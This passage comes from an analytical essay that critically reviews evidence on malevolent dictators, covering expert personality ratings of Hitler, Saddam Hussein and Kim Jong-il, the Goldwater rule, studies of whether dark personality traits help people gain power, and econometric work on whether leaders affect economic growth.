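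How the dictators' rule ended does not test Glad's theory very well either. Hitler destroyed himself and his country, while Stalin won his war and, like Mao and Kim Il-sung, died in office. Both outcomes fit the theory because Glad allows that circumstances decide how a tyrant's rule ends. Her more useful idea is that malevolent rulers may get worse as restraints disappear, so a man's conduct while he is gaining power is a poor guide to what he will do once he has it. If so, a biographer who looks only at a ruler's later years will confuse the ruler's original personality with the effects of holding power.

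Narcissism alone doesn't distinguish tyrants from other leaders. Rosenthal's list of leaders whom various writers have called narcissistic includes Alexander Hamilton, Steve Jobs, John McCain, Jimmy Carter and Carter's mother. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who spent much of his career profiling foreign leaders for the CIA, argued that a narcissist can heal a wounded society if the moment and the followers are right. His main example was Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whom Althaus and Baumann name among the autocrats who did comparatively little harm.

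### Diagnoses and ratings from a distance

In 1943, the psychoanalyst Walter Langer and the psychologist Henry Murray each wrote a psychological study of Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, using similar sources. *Understanding Madmen* (Coolidge, Davis and Segal, 2007) summarises their findings. Langer thought Hitler was a neurotic bordering on psychotic, with a messiah complex and strong sexual perversions. Murray found every classic symptom of schizophrenia in him but placed his overall personality within the normal range. Murray believed Hitler had learned to control his hysterical and paranoid tendencies and use them on a crowd.

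Both men predicted that Hitler would probably kill himself, and he did, but one correct prediction about a man facing certain defeat does not validate the rest of their analysis. Langer declared it "definitely established" that Hitler's blindness after a gas attack in 1918 was hysterical, and Coolidge and colleagues reasonably ask how he could have known. Some of Langer's more lurid material about Hitler's sexuality came from Otto Strasser, a Nazi who had broken with Hitler and whose brother had been killed on Hitler's orders.

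To assess Hitler's personality more systematically, Coolidge and colleagues wrote to 19 academics who had studied him for at least ten years and published on him. Eight replied and five took part. One of the three who declined questioned the value of the exercise, and another said he was guessing too much. Each of the five completed the informant version of the Coolidge Axis II Inventory, which has 225 statements about a person and produces scores for personality disorders and other conditions. The researchers asked them to describe Hitler as he was from age 18 until he became chancellor at 43, before power or drugs could have changed him.

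The inventory gives T scores, on which 50 is average and 70 or more suggests a disorder. Hitler's average scores were 78 for both paranoid and antisocial personality disorder, 77 for narcissistic and 76 for sadistic. Sadistic personality disorder never became an official diagnosis. It appeared in the appendix of the 1987 edition of the American psychiatric manual, and the next edition dropped it.

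To measure agreement, Coolidge and colleagues correlated each pair of raters' scores across the scales. The correlation is high when both raters give their highest and lowest scores to the same scales. The median was 0.72 across all 38 scales, but that includes easy comparisons, such as rating Hitler higher for dangerousness than for forgetfulness. For the 14 personality disorders the median was only 0.55, and one historian's ratings had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.18 with those of three others.

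A correlation also doesn't measure how severe the raters think each trait is. The five raters' scores for Hitler's narcissism ranged from 67 to 86, with two below the threshold of 70. Their scores for sadism were closer, ranging from 68 to 83, with one below the threshold.

In a separate study, Coolidge and Segal had former Iraqi nationals rate Saddam Hussein. Then Coolidge and Segal (2009), in *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?*, compared all three dictators:

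| | Hitler | Saddam Hussein | Kim Jong-il |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 academics | 11 Iraqis | 1 South Korean psychiatrist |
| Typical agreement on personality disorders | 0.55 | 0.57 | none possible |
| Sadistic | 75.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Paranoid | 78.4 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| Antisocial | 77.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Narcissistic | 76.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
| Schizoid | 67.4 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Schizotypal | 67.2 | 70.7 | 74.2 |
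| Lowest of the 14 disorders | 50.6 | 59.4 | 52.6 |
| Psychotic thinking | 73.0 | 89.9 | 78.3 |

The same six disorders ranked highest for all three men. The order of the 14 scales was also similar, with rank correlations of 0.76 between Kim and each of the others and 0.79 between Hitler and Saddam. Coolidge and Segal called the six disorders a "big six" for dictators.

The lowest scores suggest another explanation. None of the three men scored below the average person on any disorder. Saddam scored well above average on all 14, including both schizoid personality disorder, which involves a lack of interest in other people, and histrionic personality disorder, which involves craving their attention. This is probably because people who hate a man tend to agree with bad statements about him in general, though a person could conceivably have some of both disorders. That tendency would raise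 every score and make any two hated rulers look alike. To find out whether the "big six" is related to tyranny, Coolidge and Segal would have needed ratings of unpopular leaders who did not murder anyone.

The raters are a further weakness. Coolidge and Segal write that the Iraqis had known Saddam "intimately" for a median of 24 years, but that is probably too strong a word for people who had mostly lived under his rule. They found Kim's only rater through an acquaintance of Coolidge and admit they do not know how biased that rater was. They suggest defectors with political or military connections as additional informants, but defectors usually have strong reasons to dislike the ruler they fled.

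*Understanding Madmen* also wrongly places Hitler on the Russian front in the First World War, and suggests that his experiences there and the mustard gas contributed to his high score for post-traumatic stress. He served on the Western Front, and the gas attack took place in Belgium. The error does not change the historians' ratings, but it undermines the psychologists' interpretation of them. Their main hypothesis, that Hitler had paranoid schizophrenia, is also odd for a man who organised a party, won elections and outmanoeuvred experienced politicians. His average score on the scale for that disorder was 69, just under the threshold.

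For *Would You Vote for a Psychopath?* (2016), Kevin Dutton, a psychologist who writes about the advantages of psychopathic traits, asked biographers and other experts to rate leaders on another questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. Saddam Hussein scored highest, followed by Henry VIII. Hitler scored slightly lower than Donald Trump, who was then running for president. The inventory counts fearlessness, social dominance and calm under stress as well as cold-heartedness, so a bold leader can score high without being especially callous. The total score is therefore a poor measure of malevolence and an even poorer predictor of how many people someone is likely to kill.

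### Historians who stress circumstance

Historians have argued for decades about how much Hitler's character explains. Milton Himmelfarb took one side in his 1984 essay "No Hitler, No Holocaust". A. J. P. Taylor thought Hitler's foreign policy had the traditional aims of a German statesman, at least until 1939. Daniel Goldhagen argued in 1996 that German society was already so murderously antisemitic that someone like Hitler could have brought about the same crimes. Alan Bullock, one of Hitler's best-known biographers, wrote that the more he learned about Hitler, the harder he found him to explain.

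Ian Kershaw, who wrote a two-volume biography of Hitler, takes a middle position. In *Personality and Power* (2022), he examines 12 European leaders, including Lenin, Mussolini, Hitler, Stalin, Churchill, Thatcher and Gorbachev. He argues that individuals have the most scope to shape events during or just after an upheaval that has broken existing institutions. Concentrated power then increases their effect, often with disastrous results, but even dictators depend on support from the powerful people below them. Hitler had the same personality in 1913, when he was a failed artist with almost no influence. He became chancellor only after a lost war and an economic collapse, and with the help of conservative politicians who thought they could use him.

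In his biography of Hitler, Kershaw judged it highly unlikely that another German leader would have taken antisemitic discrimination as far as genocide. He also used a phrase from a Nazi official's speech, "working towards the Führer", to describe how the regime became more radical. Officials guessed what Hitler would want and competed to provide it, so many crimes needed no detailed instructions from him. This spreads responsibility much more widely, but it also means a leader's hatreds can shape a state through people who have never met him.

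Studies of the subordinates support the same conclusion. Coolidge and colleagues describe work by the psychologist Eric Zillmer and others, who reviewed inkblot tests of Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg and more than 200 tests of ordinary German soldiers and Danish collaborators. Zillmer's group found no shared pathological trait. Of 21 Nuremberg defendants, 17 had IQs in the top 5% of the population. Inkblot tests are a weak instrument, so the results don't prove that the defendants were psychologically normal, but they don't support the idea that a regime needs thousands of sadists to commit atrocities.

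Stalin's prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, signed slightly more of the surviving Soviet death lists than Stalin did. If signing them is enough to show extreme malevolence, several members of the Soviet leadership had it. Perhaps they did, because the Bolsheviks had fought their way to power and gentle people rarely lasted. But they may also have signed because refusing was dangerous. Stalin had less reason to be afraid, and he started the terror, so signing the lists is better evidence about his character than about Molotov's.

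### Bias in choosing and judging the cases

Writers on malevolent dictators usually start with the worst atrocities and then look at who was in charge. Suppose that 40 of 100 absolute rulers are malevolent, and that five of those 40 commit mass murder and nobody else does. Someone who studies only those five will find malevolence every time and may conclude that it leads to mass murder, although the other 35 malevolent rulers did not commit it. Now suppose that all 100 are malevolent because nobody else survives the struggle for power. The five will look the same, but their malevolence will no longer explain why they committed mass murder when the other 95 did not.

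In 1993, the psychologist John Mayer proposed criteria for a "dangerous leader disorder" and used them to compare Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein with Churchill, Eisenhower and George H. W. Bush. The dictators met far more of the criteria. But the criteria included murdering rivals, genocide, torture, press censorship and running a secret police, so Mayer was largely counting the deeds he wanted to explain. The only criterion all six leaders met was promoting a grand plan.

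Knowing what someone did also affects how people see everything else about them. Six days after the 11 September attacks, Immelman (2001), in *Malignant Leadership*, judged it plausible that the mastermind was a malignant narcissist, whether that was Osama bin Laden "or someone else". He inferred this from the crime, without knowing who was behind it.

Biographers who already know about a dictator's crimes can interpret small details of his life to fit them. After Germany captured Stalin's son Yakov, Stalin refused to exchange him for German prisoners, and Yakov died in captivity. Glad treats this as a sign that Stalin could cut himself off from people close to him. If Churchill had refused to rescue his own son while other men's sons stayed in the camps, many of the same biographers would probably have praised him. The arrest of Yakov's wife is harder to excuse and better supports Glad's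 reading.

The surviving sources are rarely neutral. While a dictator rules, his officials praise him and his subjects keep quiet. Afterwards, exiles, victims and former colleagues write memoirs, and the colleagues have an interest in blaming him alone. Khrushchev, a source for several of Glad's stories about Stalin, had helped carry out Stalin's purges. Many people who met these dictators liked them, and admirers' accounts mislead in the other direction. Edgar Snow's *Red Star over China* (1937), for example, gave Western readers a very flattering picture of Mao.

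Standards of violence also differ between eras. Henry VIII had two wives beheaded, and Roman emperors paid for gladiator fights to please the public. Psychologists define dark traits by comparing people with others in their own society, so a ruler who is monstrous by modern standards may have been fairly ordinary for a king of his time. This reasoning applies less to twentieth-century dictators. Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein all came to power through violent movements, but they also had their own comrades killed, which many of those comrades considered an outrage.

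The diagnoses vary widely. Hershman and Lieb, whom Althaus and Baumann cite on Stalin's betrayals, thought that both Stalin and Hitler had manic depression. Erich Fromm called Hitler a "necrophilous character", meaning someone drawn to death and destruction. Leonard and Renate Heston blamed amphetamines for the changes in Hitler's last years. Glad diagnosed him with malignant narcissism, and Coolidge and colleagues with paranoid schizophrenia. If one biography can support all of these diagnoses, it is a weak test of any of them. The writers mostly agree, though, that Hitler was grandiose and suspicious, with little regard for other people's lives. This agreement matters more than the labels do for a theory that treats malevolence as a matter of degree.

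### The Goldwater rule

Many psychiatrists think nobody should diagnose people without examining them. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* sent a questionnaire to more than 12,000 American psychiatrists, asking whether the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater was psychologically fit for office. About 2,400 replied, and nearly half of those said he was not, some with elaborate diagnoses of a man they had never met. Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what people now call the Goldwater rule. Under this rule, the association's members may explain psychiatric questions to the public in general terms, but they may not offer a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak.

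Supporters of the rule argue that television appearances and newspaper stories are a poor basis for a diagnosis, and that psychiatrists will tend to find illness in politicians they oppose. They also worry that public diagnoses will make people with mental disorders seem dangerous. A writer in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, is reluctant to call even disordered people in power "psychopaths", because others have used the label too freely.

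Critics of the rule answer that an interview is not always the best evidence, because a skilled liar may mislead the examiner, while decades of public conduct and the testimony of associates are harder to fake. Some add that psychiatrists have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous leader, as they would about a dangerous patient. Governments seeking advice have long ignored the objection. According to *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century*, psychological profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat helped President Carter in the Camp David negotiations between Israel and Egypt. After leaving the CIA in 1986, Post and his associates published profiles of Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong-il, Muammar Gaddafi and many others.

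The Goldwater rule binds only members of the American Psychiatric Association, not historians, and it is less pressing for people long dead. Kernberg calls Hitler and Stalin malignant narcissists but does not believe in diagnosing living politicians he has not seen. Coolidge and Segal's 2009 study of Kim Jong-il is open to this objection, because he was still alive and their rater was a psychiatrist. Althaus and Baumann mostly avoid the problem by discussing traits instead of disorders, since calling a candidate cruel or dishonest does not require a medical licence. But the worry about political abuse remains, because they want to identify malevolent people before those people take power.

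### How far the cases reach

A few secure examples are enough to support Althaus and Baumann's first claim about dictators, that very malevolent people have sometimes held enormous power. Those examples remain even if Speer invented the repeated film showings, Orlov embellished his account of the party, and Chang and Halliday were wrong about Mao's pleasures. Stalin signed the lists, Hitler wrote an authorisation for doctors to kill disabled patients, and Mao punished the minister who told him about the hunger. These acts meet the definition of malevolence as a failure to value other people's well-being, and no diagnosis is needed to see it.

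The worst scenarios in the 2020 essay involve a ruler who enjoys others' suffering, not merely one who ignores it, but the evidence that these dictators enjoyed it is mostly hearsay. Still, many separate stories describe Stalin toying with people he was about to destroy, and it would be surprising if all of them were false. The raters who assessed Hitler also agreed more closely on sadism than on his other main traits. Some of these men probably took pleasure in cruelty, but nobody can say how strong the pleasure was or how much of what they did came from it.

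Cases chosen because they were horrific cannot show how common malevolence is among rulers, or how much more likely malevolent people are than others to gain power. They are also weak evidence that the dictators' personalities caused the deaths, because war, ideology and the absence of legal limits were also present. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that a more rigorous analysis would be valuable but difficult.

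Coolidge and colleagues suggested also having Nazi sympathisers and Holocaust deniers rate Hitler. If his admirers also described him as paranoid and sadistic, hostility could not explain the result. A stronger study would cover every autocrat of a period, including those who did little harm, and would ask raters to judge material from before each man took power without telling them whose it was. Such material is hard to find. The fullest account of Hitler's youth comes from his friend August Kubizek, who first wrote down his memories at the request of the Nazi Party and published them in 1953, when Hitler's crimes were well known.

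## Whether malevolent people are more likely to gain power

To find out how often malevolent people gain power, researchers need to study people who sought it and failed, and people who never tried, as well as those who succeeded. Althaus and Baumann suggested that malevolent people might be overrepresented among leaders because they crave power and because their traits might help them win it. A third possibility is that they keep it longer. There is fairly consistent evidence that malevolent people want power more, mixed evidence that they are better at winning it, and hardly any evidence on whether they keep it longer.

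### Wanting power

*What is malevolence?*, by Althaus and his co-authors, cites a 2019 study by Houston in which people who scored high on any dark tetrad trait, especially narcissism or psychopathy, had stronger motives to attain power. Machiavellian people put more weight than others on wealth, fame and image. O'Reilly and Pfeffer found in 2021 that narcissists more often see organisations in political terms, are more willing to take part in office politics and think they are better at it. The evidence that sadists seek power is weaker. Early studies connected sadism with a desire for dominance, but sadists tend to have the other dark traits too, and those may explain the connection.

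Part of this evidence is circular. Some narcissism questionnaires ask whether people like having authority over others, so their scores are bound to correlate with a desire for power. People who say on a questionnaire that they want power may also be unwilling to put in the decades of work that a political career can require. Still, motivation could matter a great deal even if malevolent people have no special talent for gaining power. If they try for high office twice as often as others and succeed at the same rate, they will be twice as likely to hold it.

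### Rising in companies

Much of the discussion of psychopaths in business is based on one group of managers, who are also included in Sanz-García's 12.9% figure. In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) studied 203 professionals whom seven companies had picked for management development programmes. Babiak, a consultant, scored each of them on the Psychopathy Checklist after interviewing them, reading their personnel files, watching them at work and talking to their colleagues. Nine scored 25 or more out of 40. According to Green Left's *Corporate managers have more psychopathic traits, says study* (2011), nearly 4% reached the threshold for psychopathy, compared with 0.2% of the general population.

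If these rates are right, psychopaths are about 20 times as common among promising managers as among other people. But 4% of 203 is only eight people, and 0.2% is one person in 500, which is hard to measure without a very large sample. With Sanz-García's estimate for the Checklist, 1.2% of ordinary adults, the ratio falls to about three. The companies were not selected at random, and Babiak knew what jobs people held when he scored them. The average manager scored lower than the average member of the public, so the group consisted mostly of people with few psychopathic traits and a handful with a great many.

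The few people who scored high on psychopathy tended to hold higher positions, according to *The Psychologist*, though it calls the evidence for psychopathy in business tentative. Reviewers thought they communicated well and were good at strategy, but managed people badly and were poor team players. Their subordinates gave them bad reviews, while some of their superiors thought highly of them. This pattern would help someone rise in any organisation where superiors decide promotions without asking staff. But according to *Problem personalities in the workplace*, very few researchers have tested whether psychopathy helps people in business, though journalists and popular authors often repeat the idea that it does.

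Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that psychopathic and narcissistic traits are only weakly correlated with becoming a leader. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective as leaders. Grijalva and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, but narcissists' extraversion explained it. They are often sociable and assertive, as are many people who end up in charge. Narcissists rated themselves as more effective leaders, but other people did not.

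Studies that measure personality and power at the same time cannot show which came first. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, avoided this problem by following people for about 14 years. Students at American universities had filled in personality questionnaires for course credit, mostly before their careers began. In 2018 the researchers asked them how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in the hierarchy. They had registered their analysis plans in advance. They were interested in disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, and compared it with extraversion:

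| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People followed | 457 | 214 |
| Who reported their power | themselves | themselves and 540 coworkers |
| Effect of extraversion on power | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Effect of disagreeableness on power | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 95% confidence interval for disagreeableness | −0.04 to 0.14 | −0.12 to 0.15 |

The effects are measured on a scale similar to a correlation's. Extraverts gained more power, but disagreeable people gained about as much as everyone else. This was true of men and women, in large and small organisations, and even in companies with a harsh, combative culture. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than extremely disagreeable ones.

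The second study suggests why. Coworkers rated how people behaved, and power correlated weakly with intimidating others (0.21) and more strongly with being generous and caring (0.36). Disagreeable people intimidated others more but helped them less. Intimidation raised their power by about 0.11 and being less helpful lowered it by about 0.16, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The result is reassuring about ordinary bullies but less so about malevolent people who act strategically. A callous person with enough self-control to seem generous could intimidate people or help them, whichever was more useful, and would avoid most of the penalty. The questionnaires probably missed some of these people. The study also covers only middling power, since participants were on average 38 or 39 years old and few were likely to be running anything large. Disagreeable people did no worse than others,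 so these organisations were not filtering them out.

### Winning elections

Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics, though he thought disagreeable politicians might also struggle to keep the alliances they need. However, Joly, Soroka and Loewen (2019) found that less agreeable politicians in Belgium had more successful careers.

Althaus and Baumann cited a 2012 paper by Lilienfeld and colleagues on American presidents. The researchers estimated the psychopathic traits of 42 presidents, up to George W. Bush, from personality ratings by 121 biographers and other experts. Historians gave better performance ratings to presidents with more "fearless dominance", a mixture of boldness, social confidence and calm under pressure. Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on this trait. Impulsive and antisocial traits had little connection with performance,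 but presidents with more of them were more likely to tolerate unethical behaviour by subordinates or face impeachment resolutions in Congress. Because all 42 had already reached the office, comparing them cannot show whether psychopathic traits helped them get there. Boldness is also a poor guide to malevolence, a problem that affects Dutton's ratings of leaders too.

The essay's other main source on politicians is Nai and Toros (2020), who used expert ratings to compare a little over a dozen autocrats with well over a hundred other leaders who had stood in elections around the world. The autocrats scored higher on the dark triad. Althaus and Baumann put "experts" in quotation marks and rightly warned that the ratings may be biased. Hindsight can distort them, as it distorts judgements of dead dictators. Because many of these autocrats had won a majority of votes, Althaus and Baumann raised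 the "frightening possibility" that some voters want a leader who is at least moderately malevolent.

Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, contacted everyone standing in six German state elections in 2021 and 2022 and received usable answers from 1,632 candidates. On a six-statement scale meant to capture the Dark Factor, D, candidates averaged 2.50 out of 5, which was 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than a group of German students. Althaus and his co-authors call this gap substantial, but the two groups did not answer the same questions, so it may not be real. If it were real, and scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, people who score as high as the top 1% of students would be roughly five to ten times as common among the candidates.

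But the students had answered longer questionnaires with harsher statements. Maier and colleagues wanted an inoffensive scale that politicians would not abandon halfway through, so they asked about getting the respect one deserves, hiding things to protect one's reputation and wanting one's rivals to fail. Even kind and honest candidates almost inevitably want their rivals to fail. People agree more readily with mild statements than with statements about hurting people, and this alone could produce the gap. The candidates' age would tend to lower their scores, since they averaged 45 and dark traits tend to fade with age. Candidates with dark traits may also have hidden them or ignored the survey. Nobody can say how large the real difference is without data from students and politicians who answered the same questions.

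A comparison within the survey is more useful, because winners and losers filled in the same form. Winners had slightly lower dark scores than losers, by about 0.13 points, and the difference almost disappeared once Maier and colleagues took other personality traits into account. Sitting members of parliament did not differ from challengers, although sitting members were less likely to take part. This is modest evidence against dark traits giving candidates an advantage in elections. It is weaker evidence about the stages before an election, since parties choose whom to nominate, and 38% of respondents stood for small parties with little chance of winning seats.

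Selection might be stronger at higher levels of politics. In an expert survey by Nai, cited by Maier and colleagues, 49 top candidates in 22 countries averaged 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. Maier and colleagues describe the German candidates as somewhat lower, but on the German scale, which runs from 1 to 5, the survey average would be 3.6, more than a point above the German candidates' average. Perhaps darker politicians rise further, or perhaps experts judge famous politicians more harshly than politicians judge themselves.

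Competition between parties could also favour dark traits, even if voters dislike them. According to a reply in the comments on the 2020 essay, narcissistic and Machiavellian leaders may be better at inspiring followers and seizing opportunities. If so, a movement that excludes such leaders could lose to one that welcomes them.

### Keeping power

Althaus and his co-authors admit that there is little direct evidence on whether malevolent leaders stay in power longer. As indirect evidence, they cite studies that link dark traits to success in business and politics, and others that link grandiose narcissism and boldness to psychological well-being, which might help someone endure a stressful job. But narcissists tend to make an excellent first impression and then lose favour as people get to know them, partly because they will lie about their achievements for immediate praise.

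Anderson and colleagues also leave the question open. In a democracy or a well-run company, losing allies could end a disagreeable leader's career. A dictator can frighten or kill the allies he loses, so being disagreeable may help him stay in power. If malevolent people gain power no more often than others but keep it twice as long, they will hold twice as many top posts at any one time as they would if they lasted only as long as others.

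### The selection ratio

The selection ratio, *k*, is how many times likelier people with a trait are to reach power than people without it. Suppose malevolent people are the top 1% of the population for dark traits. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are malevolent and 9,900 are not. If each of the others has some small chance *c* of gaining power, each malevolent person has a chance of *kc*. The malevolent share of powerful people is then

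100*kc* / (100*kc* + 9,900*c*) = 0.01*k* / (0.01*k* + 0.99).

If the most malevolent 1% of people are no more likely than others to gain power (*k* = 1), they make up 1% of powerful people. Althaus and Baumann point out that lotteries and hereditary monarchies should come close to this, because nobody has to compete. If malevolent people are 9 times as likely to gain power (*k* = 9), their share is about 8%. They would have to be 99 times as likely (*k* = 99) to make up half of all powerful people.

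The weak correlations found in workplaces are compatible with a sizeable *k* among the most powerful people. Suppose that dark traits and whatever brings people to power both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.1. Then people in the top 1% for dark traits are about twice as likely as others to be among the most powerful 1%, but more than three times as likely to be among the most powerful one in a million. With a correlation of 0.2, this second ratio is about nine. For it to reach 99, the correlation would have to be nearly 0.5, far higher than any in the meta-analyses. Anderson and colleagues' confidence intervals extend to 0.14 and 0.15, so their null result does not exclude a ratio of about five for heads of government. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows whether a pattern found among office workers holds at such extremes.

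A commenter on the EA Forum used similar arithmetic against the 2020 essay. If the crimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao could happen only because all three men were in the top 1% for dark traits, he argued, then history required a coincidence with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. He soon corrected himself. The right calculation has to include all the autocrats who had the means to commit such crimes, because any of them could have been the malevolent ones. The table shows how much this changes, with 30 and 100 autocrats as examples:

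| Selection ratio *k* | Malevolent share of rulers | Chance that three particular rulers are all malevolent | Chance of at least three among 30 autocrats | Chance of at least three among 100 autocrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 2 | 2% | 1 in 129,000 | 2% | 32% |
| 9 | 8% | 1 in 1,728 | 46% | 99% |
| 20 | 17% | 1 in 211 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 99 | 50% | 1 in 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

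With 100 autocrats and no selection, the chance of three or more being malevolent would still be about one in twelve. With a ratio of nine, it would be almost certain. The objection therefore fails unless there were few capable autocrats and selection was weak. It also treats the three men as independent cases, although Mao's party came to power with Soviet help.

Another participant suggested that revolutions and other unstable periods might select so strongly for ruthlessness that *k* reaches 99. The commenter doubted this, listing rulers from Lenin to Deng Xiaoping who did not strike him as having dark triad traits. He guessed that a ratio of about five was more realistic. His guess relies on memory and only a few men, but it is in the same range as the more cautious readings of Babiak's managers and the German candidates. He also doubted that Stalin and Mao were so unusually sadistic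 for the violent peasant societies they came from. If they were only in the top 10%, the coincidence would be much smaller still.

The calculation shows that there were probably enough malevolent autocrats for malevolence to have caused the atrocities, but not that it did cause them.

The number of powerful positions matters as much as how much more likely malevolent people are to gain them. If ten people ran the projects that built transformative AI, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was among the most malevolent 1% of people, assuming that group was no more likely than others to gain power. The chance would be about 58% if they were nine times as likely.

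### Whether power makes people worse

Leaders could also be more malevolent than other people because power changed them. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, and cite two papers on the effect. In the first, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had people play games for real money in which leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by leaving the group as a whole with less. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders did this more often when the researchers gave them more followers or more freedom to choose. The researchers controlled how much power each leader had, so the result cannot be explained by greedy people wanting power more. In a second experiment with 240 people, honest leaders behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

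The second paper, by Cislak and colleagues (2018), separates power over others from control over one's own life. People who felt they had power over others were more aggressive and exploitative, while those who felt in control of their own lives were less so. A senior job usually brings both, which may be why many bosses do not become aggressive or exploitative.

Anderson and colleagues also suggest that being a chief executive may cause some people to behave badly, but their own data give this little support. They measured personality again in 2018, when some participants had gained power and others had not, and the powerful were still no more disagreeable than the rest. People may not notice or admit how they have changed, and a department head has far less power than a dictator. But if ordinary authority made people much nastier, the 2018 data should have shown some sign of it.

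In 2025, Zettler and colleagues compared D scores from about 1.8 million people in 183 countries. Average scores were somewhat higher in countries that had suffered more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about twenty years earlier. This correlation doesn't prove that these conditions raised people's scores, but it fits the idea that dark traits depend partly on what people live through.

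Selection and corruption can work together. Another commenter on the essay described a country with repeated coups, where the first ruler refuses to kill his rival generals and is killed as a result. By the fifth coup, the ruler either never minded killing or has decided he would rather kill than be killed. These two kinds of ruler look the same from outside, but a perfect test of malevolence before they took power would have identified only the first kind, so screening would not stop the second.

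Comparing hereditary rulers with rulers who seized power might help show whether cruel people are more likely to gain power or whether power makes people cruel. Hereditary rulers did not have to fight for the throne, so if they were just as cruel under similar conditions, corruption by power would be the better explanation. The comparison would need care, because hereditary rulers may also inherit their ancestors' traits, and their unusual upbringing at court could affect how they rule.

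## Whether a leader's personality changes what happens

A ruler's cruelty matters little if anyone else in the job would have done the same. On 8 November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a carpenter's time bomb wrecked the platform where he had been speaking. If he had stayed, Göring, his chosen successor, would probably have taken over, and nobody knows whether the Holocaust would have followed. Historians can't settle single cases like this, but economists and political scientists have studied many changes of leader together and have fairly good evidence that it matters who rules an autocracy. The evidence that personality explains the difference is much weaker, and hardly anyone has tested the effect of malevolence itself.

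### Leaders who died by chance

Countries often do better or worse after a change of leader, but the new leader may not be the reason. Leaders tend to lose elections during recessions, and crises can provoke coups. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of those deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They had usable data on 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000, including those of Mao and of Samora Machel, the president of Mozambique, whose plane crashed in 1986. For each death, they compared economic growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after.

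Growth fluctuates whoever is in charge, so they first worked out how much change to expect by chance. If a country's growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. Jones and Olken divided the square of each actual change by this amount and averaged the results, which gave a number they called *J*. It should be about 1 if leaders make no difference and larger if they do. For all 57 deaths it was 1.31. If a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's, the size of the effect is

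effect = √(σ² × (*J* − 1) / 5).

In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. After ten years, that would make the country about 16% richer than it would have been under an average leader.

The effect was concentrated in autocracies, where it was 2.1 points and *J* was 1.62. In democracies *J* was 1.00, which implies no effect. The clearest results came from nine autocrats whose countries had no political parties. As a check, Jones and Olken reran the test as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, and found no overall effect, as they should have. But they had only 29 deaths in autocracies and 22 in democracies, so the gap between the two groups could plausibly be due to chance.

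A sudden death can also disrupt an economy even if the successor is just as good. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, therefore designed a test that uses every leader. They calculated how much of the variation in growth between 1876 and 2010 they could explain by knowing who was in power, and got 27.5%. Much of that is luck, because some leaders happen to serve in good years. To measure the luck, they shuffled the order of each country's leaders, kept the length of every term the same, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. The shuffled leaders explained 24.4% on average, and only three of the 1,000 shuffles did better than the real order. The two methods give similar estimates:

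| Gain in yearly growth from a leader one standard deviation better | Jones and Olken | Berry and Fowler |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Autocracies | 2.1 points | about 2 points |
| Countries that switched between autocracy and democracy | not estimated | about 1.5 points |
| Democracies | none detected | none detected |

Berry and Fowler's result for autocracies alone falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but their result for countries that switched is much stronger. Democratic leaders may also matter more than the table suggests. If voters keep electing people of similar ability, replacing one with another will change little, even though a random citizen in the same office might do great damage.

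Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, reach a different conclusion about democracies. According to Berry and Fowler's summary, they found that democratic leaders differ in their effects on growth at least as much as autocrats do. They also tried to estimate each leader's contribution and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Evidence can therefore show that leaders matter in general without showing which ones helped or harmed growth. Historians who are confident about what a particular dictator caused need evidence beyond his country's growth record.

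These studies partly support Althaus and Baumann's claim. They show that outcomes depend on who rules, and not only on economic and social forces, at least where nobody can restrain the ruler. But a leader's effect includes every difference between that leader and others, such as competence, advisers and beliefs. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Machel had set up a one-party communist state and nationalised all private land, and his successor turned to free markets and made peace with the country's rebels. The change of policy explains the economic recovery well enough without any difference in cruelty.

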